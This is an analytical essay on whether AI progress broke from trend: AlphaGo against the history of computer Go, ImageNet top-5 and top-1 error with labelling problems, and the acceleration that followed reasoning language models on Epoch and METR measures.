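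AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS games, until it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44 per cent. A copy of this network then improved by playing against older versions of itself. Without search, the copy beat the Go program Pachi in 85 per cent of games.

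The value network learned to predict who would win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on whole games, it memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on only one position from each, after which both errors were 0.23. The network was then almost as accurate as rollouts that used the improved policy network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation than they did.

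AlphaGo used both networks within Monte Carlo tree search. In the selection step, it gave a larger bonus to moves the policy network rated as likely, and the bonus shrank as the program tried them. At each new position, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of an ordinary rollout. AlphaGo kept the tree search and mainly changed how the program chose and judged moves, as with NNUE in chess.

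In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan and the European champion, in all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against professionals and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

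AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It merged the two networks into one and learned only from self-play, starting with random moves (World Economic Forum, 2017). After three days of training it beat the version that played Lee Sedol 100–0, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess in AlphaZero.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates top human-level play to 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie 3–0, so it would have been stronger than Ke even if his defeat had been partly bad luck.

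### What forecasters expected

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited earlier writings about the difficulty of Go, including a 2014 magazine article that quoted Coulom, but none of these fitted a trend line. The forecasts that gave a date varied widely, and the table compares them with the Lee Sedol match.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast for a program to beat the best humans | Error |
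|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, of the Deep Blue team | 2007 | About ten years | About 1 year late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | Four years | About 1 year early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | About 8 years late |
| Michael Bowling, a researcher on game-playing AI | 2015 | Five years at most | Within the limit |

Only Yamashita's forecast was a naive extrapolation. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) uses it to argue that the few real extrapolations did better than experts' intuitions. But Yamashita made the forecast during the burst, and Brundage concedes that by 2015 the stall that followed would probably have led Yamashita to predict a later date. Updating the extrapolation with four more years of data would have made it less accurate.

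Hsu's forecast was close, but his reasons turned out to be wrong. He favoured alpha-beta search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best players, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Coulom knew the leading programs far better than most people, yet his guess, which he gave while saying he did not like to make predictions, was the least accurate of the four. He was writing during the stall, when it seemed reasonable to expect another decade of work.

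### The dispute over the size of the break

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces a later passage in which he argued that AlphaGo contained little new technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". He thought its technical precursors existed but would not have appeared as smooth steps on a graph of playing strength.

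Brundage argued that the break was smaller than it looked because DeepMind had changed the inputs as well as the method. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most other programs. It also had a large set of human games and far more hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

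When AlphaGo co-author Huang announced the result on the computer Go mailing list, one reply praised both the idea of the value network and the "surprising power of the cloud."

We can estimate the size of the break from DeepMind's ratings. Silver and colleagues equate one KGS rank with about 230 Elo points, so the old trend, at Grace's rate of one rank a year, is about 230 points a year. The table compares each version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in DeepMind's tests, which had a rating of 1929. The last column extends the old trend to the date of each version, starting from a rating of 1929 in March 2012, when programs had reached 6 dan. The three ratings from 2016 and 2017 come from DeepMind's later paper on AlphaGo Zero, which gives the Fan Hui version almost the same rating as the earlier paper does.

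| Version | Hardware during play | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in ranks | Years ahead of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest version, October 2015 | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| Single machine, October 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Fan Hui match, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | 48 of Google's neural-network chips | 3739 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
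| Ke Jie match, May 2017 | 4 of these chips | 4858 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 of these chips | 5185 | 14.2 | 8.6 |

When Yudkowsky made his claim, the published version was 5.3 years of ordinary progress ahead of its best rival. It was only 1.7 years ahead of the long-run trend, because the other programs had been falling behind that trend for more than three years. A ten-year lead requires a slower trend. Measured against the pace of 2012 to 2015, when the top rank hardly moved, the lead would have been very large. Yudkowsky was right that the program broke from recent progress and experts' expectations, but wrong that it broke from the trend of the previous three decades.

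Handicap games suggest an even smaller lead. Zen won with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. If the handicap had then fallen by one stone a year, programs would have reached even games with strong professionals in March 2016, the month of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui five months before that. Lee was stronger than most of the professionals in the handicap games, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win over him corresponds to an advantage of about one rank, so AlphaGo was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend by that match, compared with almost four years based on the Elo figures.

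### How much was hardware?

The smallest version of AlphaGo supports Brundage's case, but adding a second GPU changes the result substantially. It raises the rating from 2181 to 2738 and the lead over Crazy Stone from 1.1 ranks to 3.5. The single GPU was probably a bottleneck, with 40 search threads waiting for it to run both networks. Going from two GPUs to eight adds only another 152 points. The machine with two GPUs was still much smaller than the cluster that played Fan Hui, so AlphaGo did not need the cluster for most of its lead over older programs.

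Giving the old programs more hardware would not have closed the gap either. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, a little more than five doublings. At Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone on that many CPUs would have reached about 2450, and probably less, because gains shrink as hardware is added and clusters waste some of their power. AlphaGo would still have been three ranks ahead. In 2008, MoGo had already used 3,200 processor cores to beat Kim, but it needed a nine-stone handicap.

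Brundage's example of a rival that used GPUs also counts against a pure hardware explanation. Darkforest, a program by two Facebook researchers, combined Monte Carlo search with a policy network and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, using up to 64 GPUs. AlphaGo was far stronger with eight GPUs, and the main thing Darkforest lacked by comparison was a value network.

Darkforest does support another of Brundage's points, that neural networks were already improving Go programs before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. These earlier gains did show up on a graph of playing strength, contrary to Yudkowsky's description, although they closed only part of the gap to AlphaGo.

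DeepMind's tests of partial versions show how large that part was. On a single machine, AlphaGo with the policy network and rollouts but no value network was rated 2416, or 2.1 ranks above Crazy Stone. Adding the value network gained another 2.1 ranks, and moving to the cluster gained 1.1. By this count, about two of the 5.3 ranks came from an idea that other teams were already using, two from DeepMind's new idea and one from the extra hardware. Adding these in a different order would change the split, because the networks need GPUs to run at a useful speed.

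On a single machine with several GPUs, AlphaGo was 4.2 years of progress ahead of its best rival and 0.6 years ahead of the long-run trend line. On the full cluster, it was 5.3 and 1.7 years ahead. Brundage adjusts further, to a single GPU, which puts AlphaGo 1.1 years ahead of its rival and 2.5 years behind the line. The single-machine figures seem fairer, since ordinary programs could also have used several GPUs if they had had networks to run on them.

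In 2016 Brundage wrote that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo owed to its collection of human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, and it was stronger than all its predecessors, so computation could replace the human data. Team size is harder to adjust for, because there is no record of what a group of 20 could have achieved with the older methods.

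### Did progress return to the old pace?

DeepMind's ratings rose by about 2,000 points in the two years after the Fan Hui match, or more than four ranks a year. Progress became faster as well as jumping to a higher level, which is why AlphaGo's lead over the old trend line grew from less than two years in 2015 to more than eight by late 2017. Extra hardware during play cannot explain the rise, since the Lee Sedol version used 48 of Google's neural-network chips and the much stronger Master used four. These figures exclude the computation DeepMind used for training.

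The gains are probably overstated. DeepMind calculated the later ratings largely from games between its own programs, and such games can inflate gains, as they did for Stockfish. DeepMind also said that Master was three stones stronger than the Lee Sedol version, but at 230 Elo points per stone, the difference in their ratings would be almost five stones. Using three stones reduces Master's lead over the old trend line from 7.5 years to a little under six. Even so, extending the old line to 2017 would have given a rating that was far too low.

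Other programs caught up quickly after DeepMind published its method. In mid-2016 the forum user Uberdude compared AlphaGo to a helicopter airlift onto a summit that Zen and Crazy Stone were still climbing (*Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*). Zen needed a four-stone handicap against a professional in February 2016, but won an even game against Cho Chikun that November. For that match it ran on 44 processor cores and four GPUs, less hardware than the single-machine version of AlphaGo used. The forum thread *Zen19K 8d* reports that Zen reached 8 dan on the KGS server after its developers added a value network.

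Zen's even win came about eight months after the date the one-stone line gives. So if we leave out DeepMind's programs, the handicap record fell steadily behind its old trend for four years, then almost caught up in one. However, the player Zen beat was well past his peak. In March 2017 Zen won one of three games against the leading players of China, South Korea and Japan, which suggests it was still slightly below the very top.

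The choice of series would have mattered a lot to a forecaster in 2012. The long-run line gave a good estimate of when both Zen and the first AlphaGo would match strong professionals, but a poor estimate of how strong programs would be in 2014, when they had still not progressed past a four-stone handicap, or in late 2017, when AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than human players.

### Weaknesses that ratings missed

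After AlphaGo's second win over Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* how human observers thought its games were close, but AlphaGo won them. He later added a note that the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the argument. In that game, Lee found an unexpected move and AlphaGo replied with a series of obvious mistakes. AlphaGo had a far higher rating than any earlier program, but it could still play very badly in a position it misjudged.

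Players had exploited such weaknesses long before. In 1995 two of three trainee professionals lost to the program HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur 5 kyu, gave it 20 stones and won. He had spent many games looking for its mistakes, but the commercial version he played may also have been weaker. The website computer-go.info, which tells the story, estimates that practice against one program can improve a person's results by nine stones or more. It says Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit because their randomness makes it difficult to set up the same blunder twice.

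Go programs based on neural networks turned out to make blunders that an opponent could reliably provoke. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source engine built on AlphaGo Zero's approach. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human.

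The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacking program had not trained against. One author, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

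An Elo rating cannot represent these results because it gives each player a single number. If KataGo is far above professionals, and professionals are far above the attacking program, KataGo should almost never lose to that program. The rise from 1929 to 5185 therefore measures strength against opponents who try to play good Go. Measured by the worst result a determined opponent could force, the trend would look very different and might show little progress.

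Defences have helped only against attacks that the developers already knew about. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring positions to its training, but a new attacker still won 91 per cent of games. The researchers then put KataGo through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, after which a new attacker won 81 per cent. They also built a program with a different type of neural network, which an attacker beat in 78 per cent of games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the same ring.

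## Did ImageNet error fall at a steady rate across architectures?

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to write the best program for naming the objects in photographs, using part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each image had one official label, and a program could make five guesses per image. A program's top-5 error is the share of images for which none of its five guesses matched the label.

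The winning entry's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.25 per cent in 2017. Deep neural networks replaced the older method in 2012, and later winners introduced new network architectures.

### Features designed by hand

Before 2012, the best object-recognition programs first described many small patches of an image using a fixed formula. A common one, SIFT, records how sharply brightness changes in each direction, which picks out edges and corners. The programs then summarised the patch descriptions as one long list of numbers. A linear classifier gave the image a score for each category by multiplying each number in the list by a weight and adding the results. The programs learned the weights from labelled images, but people had designed the formula that described the patches.

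A team led by NEC Labs America won in 2010 with this kind of program. The 2011 winner, from Xerox's European research centre, summarised each image's patches as Fisher vectors, which record how the patches differ from typical ones. This lowered the error to 25.8 per cent.

### What AlexNet changed

AlexNet, the 2012 winner, took raw pixel values as its input and learned its own features. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). The first five layers were convolutional. The first of these slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and recorded how strongly each part matched each filter. The other four did the same with the previous layer's output, so they could respond to more complicated patterns.

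During training, the program compares its answers with the correct labels, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After about 90 passes through the training images, some first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to patches of colour, though nobody had designed them to do so.

Training took five to six days on two GPUs. To stop such a large network from memorising its training images, the team added shifted and mirrored copies of them and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step.

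Researchers had used the same basic procedure to train networks with many layers in the 1980s. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that those networks had too little labelled data and computing power. They recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

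A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 per cent, eight points lower than the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers of the older kind. The paper attributes 1.2 points of the improvement to the larger network that the second GPU made possible, 1.2 to a step that rescales the outputs of neighbouring units, and 0.3 to a change in how the network condenses its outputs. Together these explain about a third of the gap. Averaging five networks lowered the error to 16.4 per cent.

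Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent. That figure comes from a version that also averaged in the predictions of two networks trained on the wider ImageNet collection, while the 16.4 per cent version used only the contest's training data.

Most entrants used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and all of the top ones did by 2014, so these networks had replaced the earlier methods.

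### The winning errors, year by year

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 0.6 | 16% |
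| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 0.7 | 25% |

The first five error rates come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The last two come from slides on the ImageNet website. The organisers' chart in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows all eight years and matches these figures after rounding.

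AlexNet made the largest cut in percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of the errors that remained.

The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 more in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network, AlexNet, on the 2010 test. The lowest earlier error rates on that test were 28.2 per cent in the contest and 25.7 per cent in a later paper that used Fisher vectors. AlexNet's error rate was 17.0 per cent. These three rates are close to the winning rates in the first three contests, so the new categories can explain little of the fall.

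### AlexNet against a two-point trend

If we use the gain from 2010 to 2011 as the yearly rate before AlexNet, we get the same leads of three, four and six years that AI Impacts calculated for AlexNet.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
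| Reciprocal (1 / error) | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three results depend on a trend with only two points. A straight line passes through any two points on any scale, so the data can't show which scale is right or how far the error in a normal year might be from the line. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous" and prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal on general grounds.

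Including the best 2012 entry that used the older method changes the answer a great deal. Its error was 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Xerox team entered again, with a partner, and its error rose from 25.8 to 27.1 per cent. The new categories may have been harder, or the older method may have had little room left to improve.

The older method's error fell by only about 4 per cent a year from 2010 to 2012. At that rate, AlexNet's lead over the runner-up equalled nearly 13 years of progress on the logarithmic scale, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Neither figure is reliable, since both assume that one or two years of results reflect the long-run pace.

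### From eight years to less than a year and a half

The years-ahead calculation also leaves out what happened next, because AI Impacts' data for this case end with AlexNet. We can compare the periods before and after by their halving times. If the error falls from e₀ to e₁ over t years, the time it takes to halve at that pace is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(e₀ / e₁).

The error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, a halving time of 7.8 years. It then fell to 3.57 per cent by 2015, a halving time of 1.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell about 5.6 times as fast in the second period.

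AlexNet fits this faster line without any extra jump. At the average pace of 2011 to 2015, the error in 2012 would have been 15.7 per cent, slightly lower than AlexNet's 16.4. So the change of method seems to have made the slope steeper, starting with AlexNet. AI Impacts recorded changes of this kind in some of its other histories. For example, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press.

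A forecaster who extended the 2010–2011 line to 2015 would have been badly wrong on every scale.

| Scale on which the line is straight | Forecast for 2015 | Forecast divided by actual error (3.57%) | Year the line reaches 3.57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 16.2% | 4.5 | 2020 |
| Logarithm of error | 18.1% | 5.1 | 2033 |
| Reciprocal of error | 19.2% | 5.4 | 2084 |

The forecasts are close together, but their distances from the actual result differ widely when converted into years. ResNet was 5 years ahead of the old trend line on the first scale, 18 on the second and 69 on the third. On the logarithmic scale, the lead passed ten years in 2014, with GoogLeNet.

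The error kept falling, so the trend survived in the loose sense but not in the strict one. We cannot calculate a proper margin of error from two points, but the forecast missed by too much for that to matter much. Even if the old pace had been three times as fast, the forecast for 2015 would have been 8.9 per cent, about two and a half times the actual error. Sceptics of trend forecasts would be right that the old line was a poor guide here, though its mistake was to predict too little progress.

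The new method may not fully explain the faster pace. Park and colleagues count 79 entries in the first three contests combined, 81 in 2013 alone, and 172 in 2016. More teams meant more ideas and more computing power. However, AlexNet's success probably drew many of them in, so the growth in effort was partly a result of the change of method.

### Did newer networks bend the line again?

AlexNet's successors mostly had more layers. A network from Oxford University, which came second to GoogLeNet in 2014, had up to 19 layers. GoogLeNet added layers that condensed the data, which let its designers make it deeper and wider without much extra computation.

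Adding more layers eventually stopped reducing error. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one's first guess was wrong on 28.5 per cent of images, compared with 27.9 per cent for the shallower one. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle, it could have copied the shallower network and passed the result unchanged through its extra layers, but the training procedure failed to find that solution.

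ResNet makes it easy to find. A shortcut carries each block's input x around the block and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x.

The block only has to learn the correction F(x). If no correction is useful, training can push F(x) towards zero, and the block passes its input along unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the 18-layer network. The team then trained 152-layer networks. Each needed less computation per image than the 19-layer Oxford network, so the gain did not come from using more computation per prediction.

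The error halved every 1.7 to 1.8 years from 2011 to 2013, and every 1.2 years from 2013 to 2015. That could be a second, smaller bend, but each estimate covers only two yearly changes, and those changes varied a lot. From 2015 to 2017 the halving time lengthened to three years. Extending the 2011–2015 line to 2017 gives an error of 1.3 per cent, but the winner's was 2.25 per cent. That forecast was about one year too optimistic, a smaller miss than the earlier line, which was many years too pessimistic.

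ResNet stands out more clearly in another of the contest's tests, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. In the figures from Russakovsky and colleagues and Park and colleagues, the winning error on this test fell by 12 to 20 per cent every year except 2015, when ResNet cut it by 64 per cent, from 25.3 to 9 per cent. AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was within the usual range.

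On the same photographs, AlexNet coincided with a change in the rate of progress at naming objects, and ResNet with a sudden improvement in locating them. That improvement equaled about six years of progress at the 2011–2014 rate. Some of it may have come from better ways of drawing boxes around objects, since the ResNet team's full system did more than classify images.

Vision transformers were a bigger design change than ResNet. They divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, however far apart, while a convolutional filter covers one small area at a time. Vision transformers came after the contest ended, so we have to use top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a program's first guess matches the label. Researchers measure it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Top-1 is a harder test than top-5. On the 2010 images, AlexNet's top-1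 error was 37.5 per cent, more than twice its top-5 error.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, tested ten models on the same images. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network from about 2020, matched the original label 89.8 per cent of the time. EVA-02, a vision transformer published in a journal in 2024, matched it 91.3 per cent of the time. Top-1 error therefore fell from 10.2 to 8.7 per cent, a relative fall of about 15 per cent over roughly four years, which is slower than the pace before AlexNet.

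The comparison gives no sign that transformers made the error fall faster, but it covers only two models rather than the full record of best scores, and the two differ in training data. The result is consistent with AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which reports slower progress from 2015 to 2020 than in the preceding years.

### Human error was not the limit

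Commentators often compare these results with a human top-5 error of 5.1 per cent. That figure comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more for Russakovsky and colleagues, choosing from a list of all 1,000 categories. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images, had an error of 12.0 per cent. AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task, and their median error was 19 per cent.

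By these standards, AlexNet outperformed untrained people in 2012, and programs outperformed the better-trained annotator in 2015. That year *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, an earlier paper by the ResNet team, reported an error of 4.94 per cent, the first published result below the annotator's 5.1. The paper cautions that this does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general. Over a third of the trained annotator's mistakes were on fine distinctions, such as those between some of the dataset's 120 dog breeds. GoogLeNet made few mistakes of that kind, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors.

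The error kept falling after programs passed the human figure of 5.1 per cent. The two human annotators tended to miss different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, both got only five wrong, or 2.4 per cent, and the researchers judged that two of those five had incorrect official labels. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the winning error of 2.25 per cent in 2017 left little room for improvement. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification contest once the error was below 2.5 per cent.

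### Running into wrong labels

Top-1 accuracy reached a more definite limit. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images, using trained annotators who could consult AI suggestions. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, so choosing a single label for them is partly arbitrary, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

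After they excluded images with no valid category, 48,114 remained, and the new annotators rejected the original label on 4,150 of these. A program that was always right by the new labels would therefore match the original labels at most 91.4 per cent of the time. EVA-02 scored 91.3 per cent against the original labels.

But EVA-02 was wrong on about 3 per cent of the images whose original labels were acceptable. To reach its score, it must have matched at least 1,370 of the 4,150 rejected labels, or about a third. It probably learned to do so because the training labels contain similar mistakes. Near this limit, a higher score on the original test can mean that a program has become better at reproducing labelling errors.

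The estimate of 12 per cent is uncertain. The annotators were not experts on wildlife, and they revised some category definitions as they worked. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on only 0.3 per cent of their 1,500 images. But they were examining mistakes made by a person and GoogLeNet, so they could easily have missed a wrong label that either one had matched.

Earlier checks suggest that most of the measured progress was real. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test images that researchers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy on the new images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones, so programs had not improved merely by adapting to the original test images. Because the procedures were so similar, this check could not rule out labelling problems shared by both sets.

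Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the original images. They found that gains on the old labels no longer predicted gains on the new ones as well as before, though the two were still related. The best models' answers had also begun to match the new labels more often than the original labels did, so some models were already more accurate than the labels used to grade them.

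Researchers have built harder tests from new photographs, sketches and unusual views of objects, but many reuse ImageNet's categories and so have the same problems. Volkov and colleagues estimate that labelling errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in six of these tests as in ImageNet. They also note that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most widely reported score in visual recognition.

General-purpose AI models now recognise images too, but they do not set ImageNet records. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.4 matched 72.5 per cent of the original labels and 77.6 per cent of the corrected ones, well below EVA-02. But on single-object images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for EVA-02.

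## What happened to language-model trends when reasoning models arrived?

General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 came from a more recent change of method, the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen more than twice as fast as it did with earlier language models.

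### How reasoning models differ

Developers first pretrain a language model, which is a neural network, on a huge amount of text. The model predicts each next word or part of a word, and the developers use an algorithm to adjust its weights so that the right one becomes more likely. Until 2024, companies got most of their gains by pretraining larger models on more text with more computing power. After pretraining, they trained the models a little further to follow instructions and give answers that people rated highly.

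Developers added a long stage of reinforcement learning to the training of o1 and its successors, using problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. A program then compares the answer with a known answer or, for a coding problem, runs the code. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, so nobody has to write out worked solutions. A model that solves a problem in 3 of 20 attempts might, after learning from those three, solve similar problems in 6 of 20, which gives the next round more successes to learn from.

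Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, because they can first write pages of working, correct mistakes and try other approaches. Older models normally started their answers straight away.

Reasoning models soon held all the records. GPT-4.5, the last to set a record among non-reasoning models, scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in February 2025, five points below o1's score two months earlier. Reasoning models still start with pretraining, much as AlphaGo kept the tree search of earlier Go programs.

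### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this measure)
- an index of mathematical ability, built from competition problems and the harder FrontierMath set
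- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for each kind of model | Constant rate for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
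| Piecewise line | a + bt, with at most one bend | One change of rate, if the data support it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
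| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI then ran its expanding-window test, which checks each curve's predictions against scores not used to fit it. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The analysts squared the errors before averaging them, so one large miss counted for more than several small ones. They also dropped observations to see whether the winning curve changed, and counted another curve as roughly equal if it won in at least 5 per cent of these trials.

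Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any one of these measures, several accelerating curves did about as well as the separate trends. These curves predict similar scores six months ahead but very different ones several years ahead, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had accelerated but did not settle on an exact growth rate.

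The test shows that once a few reasoning models existed, a forecaster did better by fitting a separate line to them than by keeping the old one. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the acceleration, because before September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, this exception supports the idea that the new training caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little data to reliably detect a modest change in slope.

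### A small jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines with data from 1 September 2026. The line for ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6.4 points a year. The line for thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 of June 2026, rises by 14.2 points a year.

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the old trend line was at 132.6 and the new one at 137.3. The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Measured from the previous record, o1-mini was about 0.8 years ahead of trend, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

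By November 2026, the gap between the two lines had grown to more than 21 points, or 3.4 years of progress at the old rate. Nearly four-fifths of that gap came from the faster rate, and the rest came from the initial jump.

### Doubling times for METR's time horizon

METR's measure starts with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

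p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by how long a doubling takes.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) compared recent doubling times with the historical one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent figure, based on an article in MIT Technology Review.

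| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

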